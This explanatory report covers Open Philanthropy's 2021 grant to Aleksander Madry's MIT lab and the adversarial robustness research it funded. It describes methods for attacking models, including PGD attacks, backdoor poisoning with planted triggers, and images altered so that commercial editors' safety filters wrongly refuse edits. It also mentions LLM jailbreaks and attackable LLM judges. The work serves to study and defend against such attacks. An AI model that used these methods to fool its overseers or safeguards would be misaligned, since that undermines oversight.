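# Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant to Aleksander Madry's MIT lab for adversarial robustness research

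## What did Open Philanthropy fund at MIT, for how much and when?

In 2021 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder of AI safety work, recommended a three-year grant of $1,430,000 to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The grant was for research by Aleksander Madry, a professor of computer science there, on adversarial robustness, which is how well a machine-learning model keeps giving correct outputs when an attacker chooses its inputs within stated limits. Catherine Olsson and Daniel Dewey were the grant investigators, the staff who examine a proposed grant and make the case for it. Open Philanthropy placed the grant in its focus area of "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence" and described the research as "a means to improve AI safety".

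The official description is only a few sentences long. Other records help establish when the grant was made, how large it was, and which similar projects Open Philanthropy was funding.

The research concerns adversarial examples, which Open Philanthropy defines on the page for a related grant as "inputs optimized to cause machine learning models to make mistakes". For example, a program that sorts photographs by what they show processes each photograph as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each color at each dot. An attacker who knows the program's inner workings can calculate whether slightly raising or lowering each number makes the answer "cat" less likely, and then shift all the numbers a little accordingly. Each shift is too small to see, but there may be more than a hundred thousand of them, and together they can change the program's answer to "truck" while a person still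 sees a cat. Optimizing the shifts matters because random ones of the same size would usually leave the answer unchanged.

Madry was already known in this field. Robohub's *3Q*, an interview from before the grant, introduces him as an associate professor and a lead faculty member of the Trustworthy AI initiative at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Lab. He had just opened an MIT symposium with a talk on robustness and interpretability. His publicly stated aims differed from the funder's. In JPT's *Doing Machine Learning the Right Way*, a profile in a petroleum engineers' magazine, he said "I want society to truly embrace machine learning", and the work it describes is about making models accurate, efficient and reliable enough for that. Open Philanthropy had this focus area because it was concerned about catastrophe from advanced AI, a concern Madry took up more visibly later,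 at OpenAI.

### The date

A copy of Open Philanthropy's grants database dates the award to February 2021. Open Philanthropy's own list of its MIT grants places the robustness grant between a 2020 grant and a 2022 grant for research on AI trends, which is consistent with 2021 but doesn't confirm the month.

The award date is when the decision to make a grant was recorded, and payment follows some weeks later. Good Ventures' database, which also covers grants that Open Philanthropy recommended, lists the month of award but not of payment. According to Open Philanthropy, the median wait for universities in 2023 was 52 days from the third stage of its grant process to payment. The university then spends the money over the life of the project. Three years from February 2021 would end in early 2024, but neither the start date of the work nor the payment schedule is public, so both dates are approximate.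 The date a grant page went online is no more reliable for working out the timing. Open Philanthropy explains in *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages* that it sometimes holds a page back at the grantee's request, for instance until a press release is out.

### Whose money it was

Open Philanthropy "recommended" grants in the literal sense. It looked for projects and evaluated them, and for most of its history one foundation, Good Ventures, supplied most of the money. Good Ventures belongs to Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana. The foundation lists the MIT grant among its own, so it almost certainly paid for it.

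Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures are close but distinct. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025. In a press release on the change, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had given more than $4 billion since 2014 and was moving from one main partner to many donors. In an essay published the same day, Coefficient Giving (2025) explained that it had stayed separate from Good Ventures so that it could one day advise other donors too. Those other donors supplied over $100 million in 2024, but much less at the time of the MIT grant.

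The MIT grant may reflect broad agreement within the organization or mainly the judgment of the people closest to it, and nothing public shows which. Coefficient Giving's *Our Grantmaking So Far* sets out rules for the portfolio of each program officer, the employee in charge of a field. At least 90 percent of the portfolio should be grants that senior staff could easily imagine supporting if they knew more. These can include grants that senior staff are not actually persuaded by, up to 40 percent of the portfolio. The other 10 percent can be "discretionary", with a much shorter approval process.

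### What $1.43 million buys at MIT

The grant averages about $477,000 a year. The total is exactly $1,300,000 plus 10 percent. Open Philanthropy's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits universities to 10 percent of direct costs for overhead (buildings, utilities, central administration). That limit was in force in 2024. If it already applied in 2021, the grant most likely consisted of a $1.3 million research budget plus the maximum overhead. The budget is not public.

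The easiest way to picture the sum is in doctoral students, who do much of the work in a university lab. A cost sheet from another MIT program, Harvard-MIT Health Sciences and Technology's *REVISED Post Qual Off-Campus RA Costs for 2020-2021* (2020), puts one research assistant at $76,219 for the year from June 2020. That covers:

- a stipend of about $42,600, slightly above the $40,533 standard rate in MIT's *AY2021 Graduate Student Stipends & Support FAQ*;
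- half of the student's tuition, about $26,700, with MIT paying the other half;
- a 10 percent fee on both.

Dividing $477,000 by $76,219 gives a little over six students at a time, or nearly nineteen student-years across the whole grant.

The sheet is for health sciences students working off campus, so it only approximates costs in Madry's lab, but the next year's general figures give nearly the same result. MIT's *Stipends for Full-Time Research and Teaching Assistants* lists a doctoral stipend of $41,856 and tuition and fees of $55,878 for 2021–22. MIT was by then covering 53 percent of research assistants' tuition, a share that rose to 55 percent in July 2022 according to MIT's *Research Assistant Tuition Subsidy Increase*. With 10 percent overhead, one student cost a lab roughly $75,000.

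MIT's full overhead rate for on-campus research was 51.8 percent in the fiscal year of the award and 59 percent two years later, according to MIT's *Federal Research Facilities and Administrative (F&A) Rates*. On federal awards, MIT does not apply the rate to tuition. Applying 51.8 percent to the stipend alone would raise the yearly cost of the student on the health sciences sheet to about $91,000, and the same grant would support five students. MIT has these overhead costs whoever the sponsor is, and its *Under-recovery of F&A Costs* says it must use other funds to cover what the sponsor does not pay. On these figures, MIT was adding about $15,000 per student per year to the project.

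The grant could support at most six students, and fewer if it also paid for postdoctoral researchers, travel or computing time. How Madry's lab divided the money is unknown.

### The other robustness grants

Open Philanthropy funded several other academics in this field at about the same time as Madry. Its page on a grant to Carnegie Mellon University, for work by Zico Kolter, matches the MIT page almost word for word. The phrase "on adversarial robustness as a means to improve AI safety" also appears in Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Adversarial Robustness Research (Dimitris Tsipras)* and *UC Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research*, which concerns Cihang Xie, and in Good Ventures' entry for Ludwig Schmidt at the University of Washington. Open Philanthropy says that its communications team drafts these pages and the investigator approves them. The phrase therefore looks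 like shared wording for a batch of grants, and is weak evidence of what Madry himself had proposed to do.

The dates also suggest that the grants were made as a batch. Open Philanthropy's page for Xie's second grant dates his first to January 2021, a month before the one to MIT. Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* dates Robin Jia's grant to August 2021, and Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — Adversarial Robustness Research (Shibani Santurkar)* gives the same month for Santurkar's. Aditi Raghunathan, then at Berkeley, also received a grant that month, and a larger one after she moved to Carnegie Mellon. The table omits her first grant and gives an exact month only where a record supplies one.

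| Researcher | University | Amount | Award date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry | MIT | $1,430,000 | February 2021 |
| Ludwig Schmidt | Washington | $730,000 | Unconfirmed |
| Aditi Raghunathan | Carnegie Mellon | $343,235 | After August 2021 |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | Unconfirmed |
| Shibani Santurkar | Stanford | $330,792 | August 2021 |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | Unconfirmed |
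| Robin Jia | Southern California | $320,000 | August 2021 |
| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 | January 2021 |
| Cihang Xie (second grant) | UC Santa Cruz | $114,000 | After January 2021 |

MIT's share is about a third of the $4.2 million in the table, and nearly twice the next largest grant. Seniority probably explains part of the gap. The funder described the grants to Tsipras, Schmidt, Jia and Xie as support for "early-career" research, whereas Madry already ran an established group. But seniority cannot explain all of it, since Kolter was also an established professor and received less than a quarter as much. The table is also incomplete. Open Philanthropy lists robustness grants to the University of Tübingen for Wieland Brendel ($590,000) and Matthias Hein ($300,000), and one to Arizona State University ($200,000).

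Three of the other recipients had close ties to Madry. Tsipras and Santurkar had been doctoral students in his lab, and Schmidt and Tsipras were among his co-authors on the 2017 paper that popularized adversarial training, the field's standard defense. Grants to those three add up to about $1.39 million, almost as much as the MIT grant. In total, Open Philanthropy gave Madry's lab and these three researchers around $2.8 million, two thirds of the total in the table. That is a considerable investment in one school of thought within robustness research, though Open Philanthropy may not have seen it that way.

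### What the public record leaves out

Madry's lab has no known follow-on grant, though Xie and Raghunathan both received them. As of November 2025, Open Philanthropy's list of MIT grants had only one entry for adversarial robustness. Open Philanthropy gave more to a separate MIT project on AI trends and impacts, which received four grants totaling about $20.3 million between 2020 and 2025. There is no recorded reason for the lack of a second robustness grant, and Madry may never have asked for one.

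Open Philanthropy also has not published milestones for the research or an evaluation of how it went. It may not have a formal final report either, since it says it usually follows up with a call or a short form, commonly every six months, in place of formal reporting for most grants. It very probably wrote an internal case for the grant, because it has a template for such write-ups, but it has not released one.

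Open Philanthropy did not publish its reasons for the MIT grant, but it did for a much smaller grant of $100,000 to Stanford, which funded machine learning security research by Dan Boneh and his doctoral student Florian Tramer. Dewey was the investigator on that grant too. Open Philanthropy called Tramer "a very strong PhD student" and explained that security research "probes worst-case performance of learned models", which it considered a promising way to make sure that models do the right thing in general. Dewey may well have viewed Madry's work similarly, but that is an inference from the Stanford grant.

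## Why would a funder worried about advanced AI pay for adversarial robustness?

The most likely reason is that people who worry about advanced AI worry most about rare, severe failures, and adversarial robustness researchers deliberately search for such failures and try to train models to avoid them. Open Philanthropy published no reasons for the MIT grant, so this explanation has to rely on Madry's papers, the funder's remarks on related grants, and an earlier paper by one of the grant investigators.

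### Training against the worst case

Madry's name in the field rests largely on one paper. Earlier defenses mostly targeted particular attacks, and new attacks kept breaking them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began instead by writing down what a robust model should withstand, and then trained for exactly that:

> min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

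- x is an input, such as the numbers that make up a photograph, and y is its correct label.
- θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is.
- δ is the change an attacker adds to the input, and S is the set of changes the attacker may choose from.
- E is the average over all the inputs and labels the model might meet.

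In the main experiments, S contains every change that alters each number by at most a fixed amount ε (epsilon), called the perturbation budget.

In the inner part of the formula (the max), the attacker picks the allowed change that does the most damage. The trainer then picks parameters that keep this worst-case damage as small as possible (the min). Ordinary training uses the same formula without the max. If the trainer could bring the whole expression close to zero, almost no allowed attack would work, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

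A toy classifier shows how small changes to an image can change its label. It multiplies each of the image's 10,000 brightness values, which run from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01. It adds up the results and labels the image "cat" if the total is above zero and "truck" if it is below. Suppose a photograph scores +1. An attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight by 0.02 and raises every other value by 0.02. Each shift lowers the score by only 0.0002, but all 10,000 together lower it by 2, to −1, which changes the label from "cat" to "truck". Shifts of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.02.

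In this toy case the attacker can read the best change straight off the weights. In a neural network the effect of each number depends on the others, so the attacker has to search. The paper's method for this is projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original input.
2. Calculate, for each number in the input, whether raising it slightly would increase or decrease the loss.
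3. Move every number one small step in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Pull back any number that is now more than ε from its original value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times.

In adversarial training, the trainer runs this attack, PGD, against the current model for each batch of images, then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images, keeping their correct labels. Madry's group used seven PGD steps per image on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny color photographs in ten classes, so training took roughly eight times as much computation.

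The guarantee depends on PGD finding the worst change, which it might not do. To check, the group restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. These results are good evidence for the group's conjecture that no attack based on gradients, the slopes calculated in step 2, would do much better, but they don't prove it.

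On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network classified 87.3 percent of ordinary images correctly, and 45.8 percent under a 20-step PGD attack that could change each pixel's color values by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. With normal training, the same network got 95.2 percent of ordinary images right. Mądry and colleagues called the robustness "significant" but "still far from satisfactory". It was still a large advance, because a similar undefended network scored 0 percent under attack in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026).

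For the present state of the art, Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, took 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from the public leaderboard RobustBench.

| CIFAR-10 network | Ordinary images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended (Salvatore and colleagues) | 94.8% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained, 2017 (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Most robust on the leaderboard (Bunzel) | 93.6% | 75.3% |

The first and last rows use AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that is harder to withstand than PGD alone, so the table if anything understates the progress since 2017. Even so, the best model gets about one image in four wrong under attack, though the task has only ten classes and thumbnail-sized images. None of the 98 models is newer than 2024.

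### What the networks were relying on

Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Madry's network on ordinary inputs by about eight percentage points. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), a paper from the same lab, proved that such a loss is unavoidable in some problems.

Their example has one strong clue, which matches the correct label 95 percent of the time, and many weak clues, each almost pure noise with a slight lean toward the correct label. If there are 10,000 weak clues, each with a lean of 0.03 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise mostly cancels out and their average is right about 99.9 percent of the time. But an attacker who shifts each weak clue by just 0.06 reverses the lean, and the average is then wrong about 99.9 percent of the time. The strong clue is far too large for this attacker to flip, so a classifier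 that relies on it alone is robust but only 95 percent accurate. To do better, a classifier has to use the weak clues, which makes it fragile. They prove that any classifier that is at least 99 percent accurate on ordinary inputs in this setting gets at most 19 percent right under attack, however much data it trains on.

Real photographs may not work this way, and the authors left open whether a perfectly accurate and robust classifier could exist for them. In practice, robust models have remained less accurate. Bunzel compared them with undefended models of the same or a similar design and found that their accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on the larger ImageNet collection. Only two robust models beat their undefended counterparts, both by less than half a point.

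Tsipras and colleagues also found a benefit of robustness that may have interested a safety funder more than the theorem. When they changed images by much more than the usual limit to fool a robust network, the results often looked to people like the class the network mistook them for. Images altered to fool a standard network looked noisy. Robust networks therefore seemed to rely on features that people can see.

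*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes the lab's best-known experiment, which examined what standard networks rely on. The team took each training photograph, say of a dog, and picked another class at random, say cat. They altered the photograph imperceptibly until a standard network classified it as a cat, then labeled it "cat". To a person, the resulting photographs look ordinary but have the wrong labels. The team trained a new network on them from scratch and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs.

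The new network scored 63.3 percent, against 95.3 percent after training on the normal collection. If adversarial changes were meaningless glitches of the first network, it should have scored about 10 percent, the rate for guessing. The changes therefore carried real information about what cats look like, in patterns called non-robust features, which networks can use but people can't see.

The changes might also have made the dog images look faintly like cats, but a second version of the experiment weakens that explanation. Every dog was labeled "cat", and each other class likewise got one fixed wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible content would give wrong answers in the test. The new network still scored 43.7 percent.

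The finding has limits, some of which the authors acknowledged. A critic, Preetum Nakkiran, had built adversarial examples that do not use such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one particular trained network. So the 2019 paper's title is too sweeping, but the experiment establishes that useful, invisible features exist and that standard training picks them up.

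In the profile that JPT excerpted, Madry said that image classifiers may look superhuman, but "they didn't actually solve the classification problem we intend them to solve". The networks had done what their training rewarded, but in ways nobody intended. People who worry about advanced AI fear that far more powerful systems will do the same.

### The safety argument

The connection to advanced AI is an inference from related documents, which repeatedly mention worst-case behavior. Worst-case behavior was the stated reason for the small Stanford grant that Daniel Dewey investigated. Dewey also handled a $2,351 contract that reimbursed four researchers for technology costs in a study of robustness to unforeseen adversaries. Open Philanthropy expected the study to "accelerate progress in adversarial, worst-case robustness".

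Catherine Olsson, the other investigator on the MIT grant, had co-written *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) while at Google Brain. The paper proposed a contest with no perturbation budget. Defenders would submit a model that told birds from bicycles and could decline to answer. Attackers could submit any image, provided human judges all agreed on what it showed. A single confident wrong answer would break the model, and the first model to survive 90 days would win the main prize. The paper's goal was systems that never make confident mistakes, as protection against accidents as well as attacks. One of its examples was a self-driving car whose vision system is sure that nobody is in the road when somebody is.

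Adversarial robustness matters more when a system controls more. An error rate of one in a million is excellent for sorting photographs but could be disastrous for a system capable of irreversible harm, since one failure may be enough. Errors can also be easy to find even when they are rare. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial dataset on which researchers could reliably find mistakes in a model that failed on fewer than one in 100 million ordinary inputs.

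The argument also applies without a human attacker. Developers often cannot write down what they want from an AI system, so they train a second model, the overseer, to imitate human judgments and use its scores to train the system. Two of Olsson's co-authors, Paul Christiano and Tom Brown, had worked on this technique in 2017. Training is then a search for behavior that the overseer scores highly, much as PGD is a search for inputs that raise the loss. If there are outputs that the overseer rates as excellent but people would reject, a strong enough search will tend to find them. Gilmer and colleagues similarly described adversarial robustness as an instance of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. A more capable system searches more effectively, so its overseer has to be more robust.

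On this view, Madry's formula describes how to train better overseers by finding the outputs that fool them most and training them on those outputs. Open Philanthropy probably had something close to this in mind.

### Objections

The best-known criticism is that nobody attacks real systems with invisible changes. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product or service whose attackers would need to make changes indistinguishable from the original input, and could not find a compelling example. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. An attacker can also try unmodified inputs until the system gets one wrong, which is easier if the defense lowers accuracy on those inputs. Gilmer and colleagues also tested Madry's defense for handwritten digits, the best available at the time, against an attacker who could change the image's background freely, and its accuracy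 fell to zero. Drawing a random line across the digit usually fooled it within about six tries.

The paper's acknowledgments thank Olsson for comments, so she probably knew this criticism well before 2021. The criticism applies to work that claims to improve security, and the paper expressly exempts research with other motives. Tiny changes are also practical for research because they leave the correct label unchanged, so a computer can grade an attack without a human judge. A model that fails against a tightly limited attacker will also fail against one with fewer limits.

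According to the same paper, however, the researchers who popularized the small-change problem meant it as a toy problem whose solution would carry over to harder ones, and by 2018 the best solutions had not carried over. This is awkward for a safety funder because nothing limits an AI system in training to small changes, so an overseer that is robust only to those would be little help.

Open Philanthropy evidently did not distinguish security from alignment as sharply as another complaint does, which is that robustness belongs to security, which deals with outside attackers, and not to alignment, which deals with what the system itself is trying to do. Olsson and Dewey also investigated a $150,000 grant for a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and related work, which the funder's AI-risk team hoped would "help advance the field of machine learning security", according to Longterm Wiki's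 *Berryville Institute of Machine Learning*.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Madry, Nicholas Carlini and others gave reasons unrelated to attackers for studying defenses. They called the gap in robustness between people and machines "astonishingly large" and took it as a sign that the two make decisions in fundamentally different ways.

Salvatore and colleagues have since measured one form of that difference. They generated many images that a network confidently assigns to one class and estimated the number of independent directions in which those images vary. For a standard network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. For real photographs of a class, it was about 10. Nearly any image is therefore close to one that the network would confidently classify as a cat. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower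 estimates, but even the most robust remained far from the human range. Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a "warmup problem" for alignment.

That description is fair, but it supports only the limited claim that adversarial examples are a measurable case of a model learning something other than what its developers intended. A system could perceive the world exactly as people do and still pursue harmful goals.

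The most damaging objection is that progress has been slow. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that even the toy problem of small changes remains largely unsolved after a decade, and argue that the move to language models has made matters worse. They first called the paper *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, but had retitled it *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* by the time it appeared at a leading conference in 2026. The criticism comes from within the field. Carlini, who worked on the contest paper with Olsson, is a coauthor, as is Florian Tramer, whose doctoral research at Stanford Open Philanthropy had funded.

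The 2017 formula helps explain their argument. For image classifiers, S is a small region around a photograph and L measures error in the label. For a language model, an attacker may type anything, so S has no useful boundary. The failure is usually a "harmful" answer, which nobody has formally defined, so there is no clear L either. Text also comes in discrete units, so an attacker can't change it gradually as PGD does with brightness, and people still find better attacks than automated searches do. Developers do train language models on known attacks, a method descended from adversarial training, but it isn't expected to cover unknown attacks, as the original was meant to.

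Testing is also harder, because researchers commonly use one language model to judge whether another's answer is harmful, and Rando and colleagues cite evidence that these judges may be vulnerable to attack. Such a judge is a simple overseer, so this evidence supports the safety argument. It also counts against the idea that research on images had already produced the remedy.

The paper also covers the more hopeful views that newer models are noticeably harder to attack than older ones and that several layers of safeguards may make failures rare enough. It says average behavior may be improving but reports barely any improvement in the worst case, which is what Open Philanthropy said it cared about. Layered safeguards may be enough where an occasional failure is tolerable, but not where one failure would be catastrophic.

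Rando and colleagues still recommend more work on small, well-defined problems, because researchers can at least measure progress there. They see little hope of solving the vaguer problems of language models if the precise ones remain unsolved. This is a better defense of a grant like Madry's than any claim that invisible changes to photographs are dangerous in themselves.

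## What did Madry's lab produce during the grant?

The lab kept working on attacks and defenses but also put much of its effort into data attribution, which traces a model's output back to the training examples that shaped it. The acknowledgements in the lab's papers, where researchers name their funders, are the best guide to what the grant paid for.

Five papers from October 2021 to July 2023 name Open Philanthropy:

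- Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, defended image classifiers against stickers and similar objects.
- Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, predicted a network's answers from the list of images it had trained on.
- Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, altered photographs so that AI tools would edit them badly.
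- Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, made data attribution far cheaper.
- Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, searched training sets for images that an attacker had planted.

Two of these five papers are about attacks on image models, two are about data attribution, and the last applies data attribution to a security problem. The lab seems to have broadened its interests rather than dropped robustness, though none of the papers develops adversarial training. This tally is only a rough guide because it leaves out other work the lab published in these years and includes nothing from 2024.

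All five papers also list support from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and DARPA, the US military's research agency, and the paper on stickers adds the US Air Force. Some of this support predated the grant. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramer, Carlini and colleagues, February 2020) listed Madry's support as two NSF awards and a DARPA contract. It credited Open Philanthropy with a gift to Tramer, so it would probably have mentioned one to Madry. The same DARPA contract and one of the NSF awards still appear in the July 2023 paper. Open Philanthropy had therefore joined funders who were already paying for the lab's research, and the papers do not break down who paid for what.

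Ten people besides Madry, all with MIT addresses, wrote the five papers. Andrew Ilyas and Guillaume Leclerc each worked on four. Saachi Jain, a lead author on the sticker paper, is very probably the Saachi Jain who now heads safety at OpenAI.

### Guarantees against stickers

A patch attack is more realistic than an invisible change to the whole image. The attacker can change one small area of the image in any way, as a person could by putting a sticker on a road sign or wearing patterned glasses.

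Several defenses against patches had done well in tests until someone designed a stronger attack. Salman and colleagues wanted a certificate instead, meaning a proof that no patch up to a given size can change the model's answer for a particular image. They started from a technique called derandomized smoothing, by Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi:

1. Make 224 copies of an image that is 224 pixels wide. In each copy, black out everything except one vertical strip 19 pixels wide, starting at a different column each time.
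2. Have a network classify every copy from its strip alone.
3. Give the image the label with the most votes.

A square patch 32 pixels wide covers about 2 percent of the image and touches at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 strips. At worst, it moves 50 votes from the leading label to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by 100. If "cat" beats "dog" by 170 votes to 40, no such patch can change the answer. If the count is 130 to 60, a patch might change the answer by making the count 80 to 110.

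The network has to recognize objects from narrow strips of an image, and the convolutional networks in earlier versions were poor at this. Those networks combine neighboring pixels step by step, including the black pixels outside the strip. The lab used a vision transformer, which divides the image into small squares and can relate any square to any other from the start. It can also discard entirely black squares, which saves a lot of computation.

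The table gives results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 is a standard convolutional network, and ViT-B is the largest vision transformer the lab tried. "Certified" is the share of images that the model is guaranteed to classify correctly under any patch covering 2 percent of the image.

| Model | Ordinary images | Certified | Seconds per 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|
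| ResNet-50, undefended | 76.1% | none | 0.67 |
| ViT-B, undefended | 81.8% | none | 0.95 |
| PatchGuard, the best earlier defense | 55.1% | 26.0% | 3.05 |
| ResNet-50, smoothed | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 |
| ViT-B, smoothed, 37-pixel strips | 73.2% | 38.2% | 58.7 |
| ViT-B, smoothed, every tenth 19-pixel strip | 68.3% | 36.9% | 3.2 |

This was a big improvement on earlier certificates, and the last row shows that the method need not be slow. The paper's claim that accuracy on ordinary images is close to an undefended model's is more generous, because it holds for ResNet-50, which has less than a third as many parameters as ViT-B. Compared with the same transformer without the defense, accuracy drops by 8.6 percentage points, about as much as it does with adversarial training on ImageNet. The defense still gives no correct, guaranteed answer for about three images in five.

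### Attacks that protect photographs

The paper on image editing, whose code the lab released as PhotoGuard, uses adversarial examples to protect people. Anyone can download a stranger's photograph and have an AI model place that person in a fake scene. Salman and colleagues proposed that people "immunize" their photographs before posting them, by making an invisible change that causes the model to fail.

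The lab targeted Stable Diffusion, a freely available image model. When the model edits a photograph, a component called an encoder first compresses it into a shorter list of numbers. The model then adjusts those numbers over many steps to fit a written request and turns the result back into a picture. The lab used PGD, the attack that adversarial training relies on, to find a change to the photograph of at most 16 on the 0-to-255 color scale. This change makes the encoder's output resemble that of a plain gray image, so the rest of the model works from the wrong starting point.

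A stronger version of the attack is designed to turn the final picture gray, whatever the request. Running PGD through every step of the editing process needed more memory than the lab's largest graphics processor had, so the team used only a few steps. In one example, the request was to turn a photograph of two men watching tennis into a wedding picture. The edited picture still showed the men in wedding suits after the encoder attack, though with visible flaws, but showed no suits after the stronger attack.

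To measure the effect, the team compared 60 edits of protected photographs with the same edits of unprotected ones. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the average was 0.58 with the encoder attack and 0.50 with the stronger attack. When the team added random noise of the same size instead, the average was 0.75.

These scores show that protection changes the edits, but not that it makes them unconvincing. For each edit, the team also searched for a random starting point that worked well on the unprotected photograph, then reused it on the protected one. This isolates the effect of the protection, but a forger could try many starting points on the protected photograph. The experiment doesn't measure how often that would succeed.

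Salman and colleagues acknowledged that cropping, rotating or filtering a photograph might remove the protection, and that it might not work on future models. To address the second problem, they proposed that the companies that build the models offer a tool for immunizing photographs and train each new model so that the old protective changes still disrupted it. Robustness research usually assumes that a model's developer is trying to defeat the attack, but here the developer would help it succeed. The researchers suggested that policy should encourage or even compel such cooperation.

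Later work confirms that the protection was fragile. *BlurGuard* (2025) shows that existing protections can be removed, which it says Hönig and colleagues had already noted, and offers a sturdier version. It also points out that no protection helps once an unprotected copy is public, and suggests that future work study blocking unverified users from editing models. In *TarPro* (2025), Shen, Quan and colleagues tried to block sexual or otherwise unsafe edits while still allowing normal ones.

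*MIRAGE* (2026) addresses a more basic limitation of earlier methods, which usually need the model's internal parameters. Companies such as OpenAI and Google do not release these for their image editors. *MIRAGE* instead alters a photograph so that the company's own safety filter mistakes it for forbidden content and blocks the edit. This worked more than 88 percent of the time against several commercial editors. But a company that made its filter robust to such alterations would also remove the protection. The result is also evidence that safety filters in current products still make mistakes on invisibly altered images, although here the mistake is an unnecessary refusal.

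### Predicting a network from its training data

*Datamodels* studies how a network's answer on a particular image depends on the images in its training set. The direct way to find out is to remove some training images, retrain the network and see what changes. Ilyas and colleagues did this on a very large scale, then looked for a simple formula to predict the results.

For the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10, the main procedure was:

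1. Pick a random half of the 50,000 training images.
2. Train a new network on that half.
3. Record the network's margin on each test image, meaning its score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one. A negative margin is a wrong answer.
4. Repeat with 300,000 different halves.
5. For each test image, fit a formula that predicts the margin from which training images the network saw.

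The formula is only a sum:

> predicted margin = θ₀ + the sum of θᵢ over every training image i in the subset

Each training image i has a weight θᵢ, which is positive if including the image helps the network get this test image right and negative if it hurts. θ₀ is a constant. Fitting chooses the weights that minimize the average squared error of the predictions plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty is included to set most weights to zero, because a given test image should depend on only a few training images.

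Suppose there are just four training images, A to D, and one test image of a cat. Networks trained on each possible pair give these margins:

| Training pair | A, B | A, C | A, D | B, C | B, D | C, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin on the cat | 4 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 | −2 |

With θ₀ at zero and no penalty, the weights A = 3, B = 1, C = −2 and D = 0 fit every pair exactly. A might be a very similar cat and C a dog in the same pose. The formula can then predict untried cases. Training on all four images should give a margin of 2, which is a correct answer. Removing A should lower the margin to −1, so the network would get the cat wrong.

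The formula's predictions were very accurate, although the authors say they have very little justification for assuming that real networks are this simple. On new random halves of the training set, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the true margins, averaged over repeated training runs. The formula also worked when the team removed specific groups of images, a case it had not been fitted to. There, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a collection of satellite photographs.

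The team used the weights to find out how few training images a correct answer can depend on. For about half of the CIFAR-10 test images they examined, removing some 200 well-chosen training images, or 0.4 percent of the total, was enough to make networks misclassify the test image. For a fifth, removing fewer than 40 was enough. Mislabeling training images is more damaging than removing them, and 35 wrong labels could flip half of the answers. This is also a robustness result, but the attacker changes the training data rather than the test image.

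A datamodel describes what a training method produces on average, not one particular network. Two networks trained on the same data can disagree on individual images because of random choices during training. Datamodels also require training so many networks that nobody could do this with a large language model. Even with a very fast method that trained 40,000 small networks a day on a machine with eight high-end processors, 300,000 networks took about a week, and the project trained around four million in total.

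### Finding planted images

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* applied datamodels to security. In a backdoor attack, someone might add a small red square to 1 percent of the training images and label them all "dog". The trained network then works normally on other images but labels any image with a red square "dog".

Many defenses looked for training images that seemed out of place. Khaddaj and colleagues argued that this cannot work in general, because a trigger need not look different from an ordinary feature. They pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures and kept the correct labels, and networks trained on them tended to classify other animals wearing hats as cats. Even unmodified ImageNet contains a natural backdoor, since adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a network label it "tennis ball". The lab's 2019 work on non-robust features had encountered the same problem.

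A defense therefore has to assume something about the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues assumed that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They defined a feature's strength as how much adding one more training image with that feature raises the network's output on images that have it. An effective trigger should be strong by this definition, because a few planted images have a large effect. Datamodel weights let the defender estimate strength for many possible groups of images at once. A search algorithm then looks for the group whose members most strongly support each other, and the defender deletes the most suspicious images and retrains the network.

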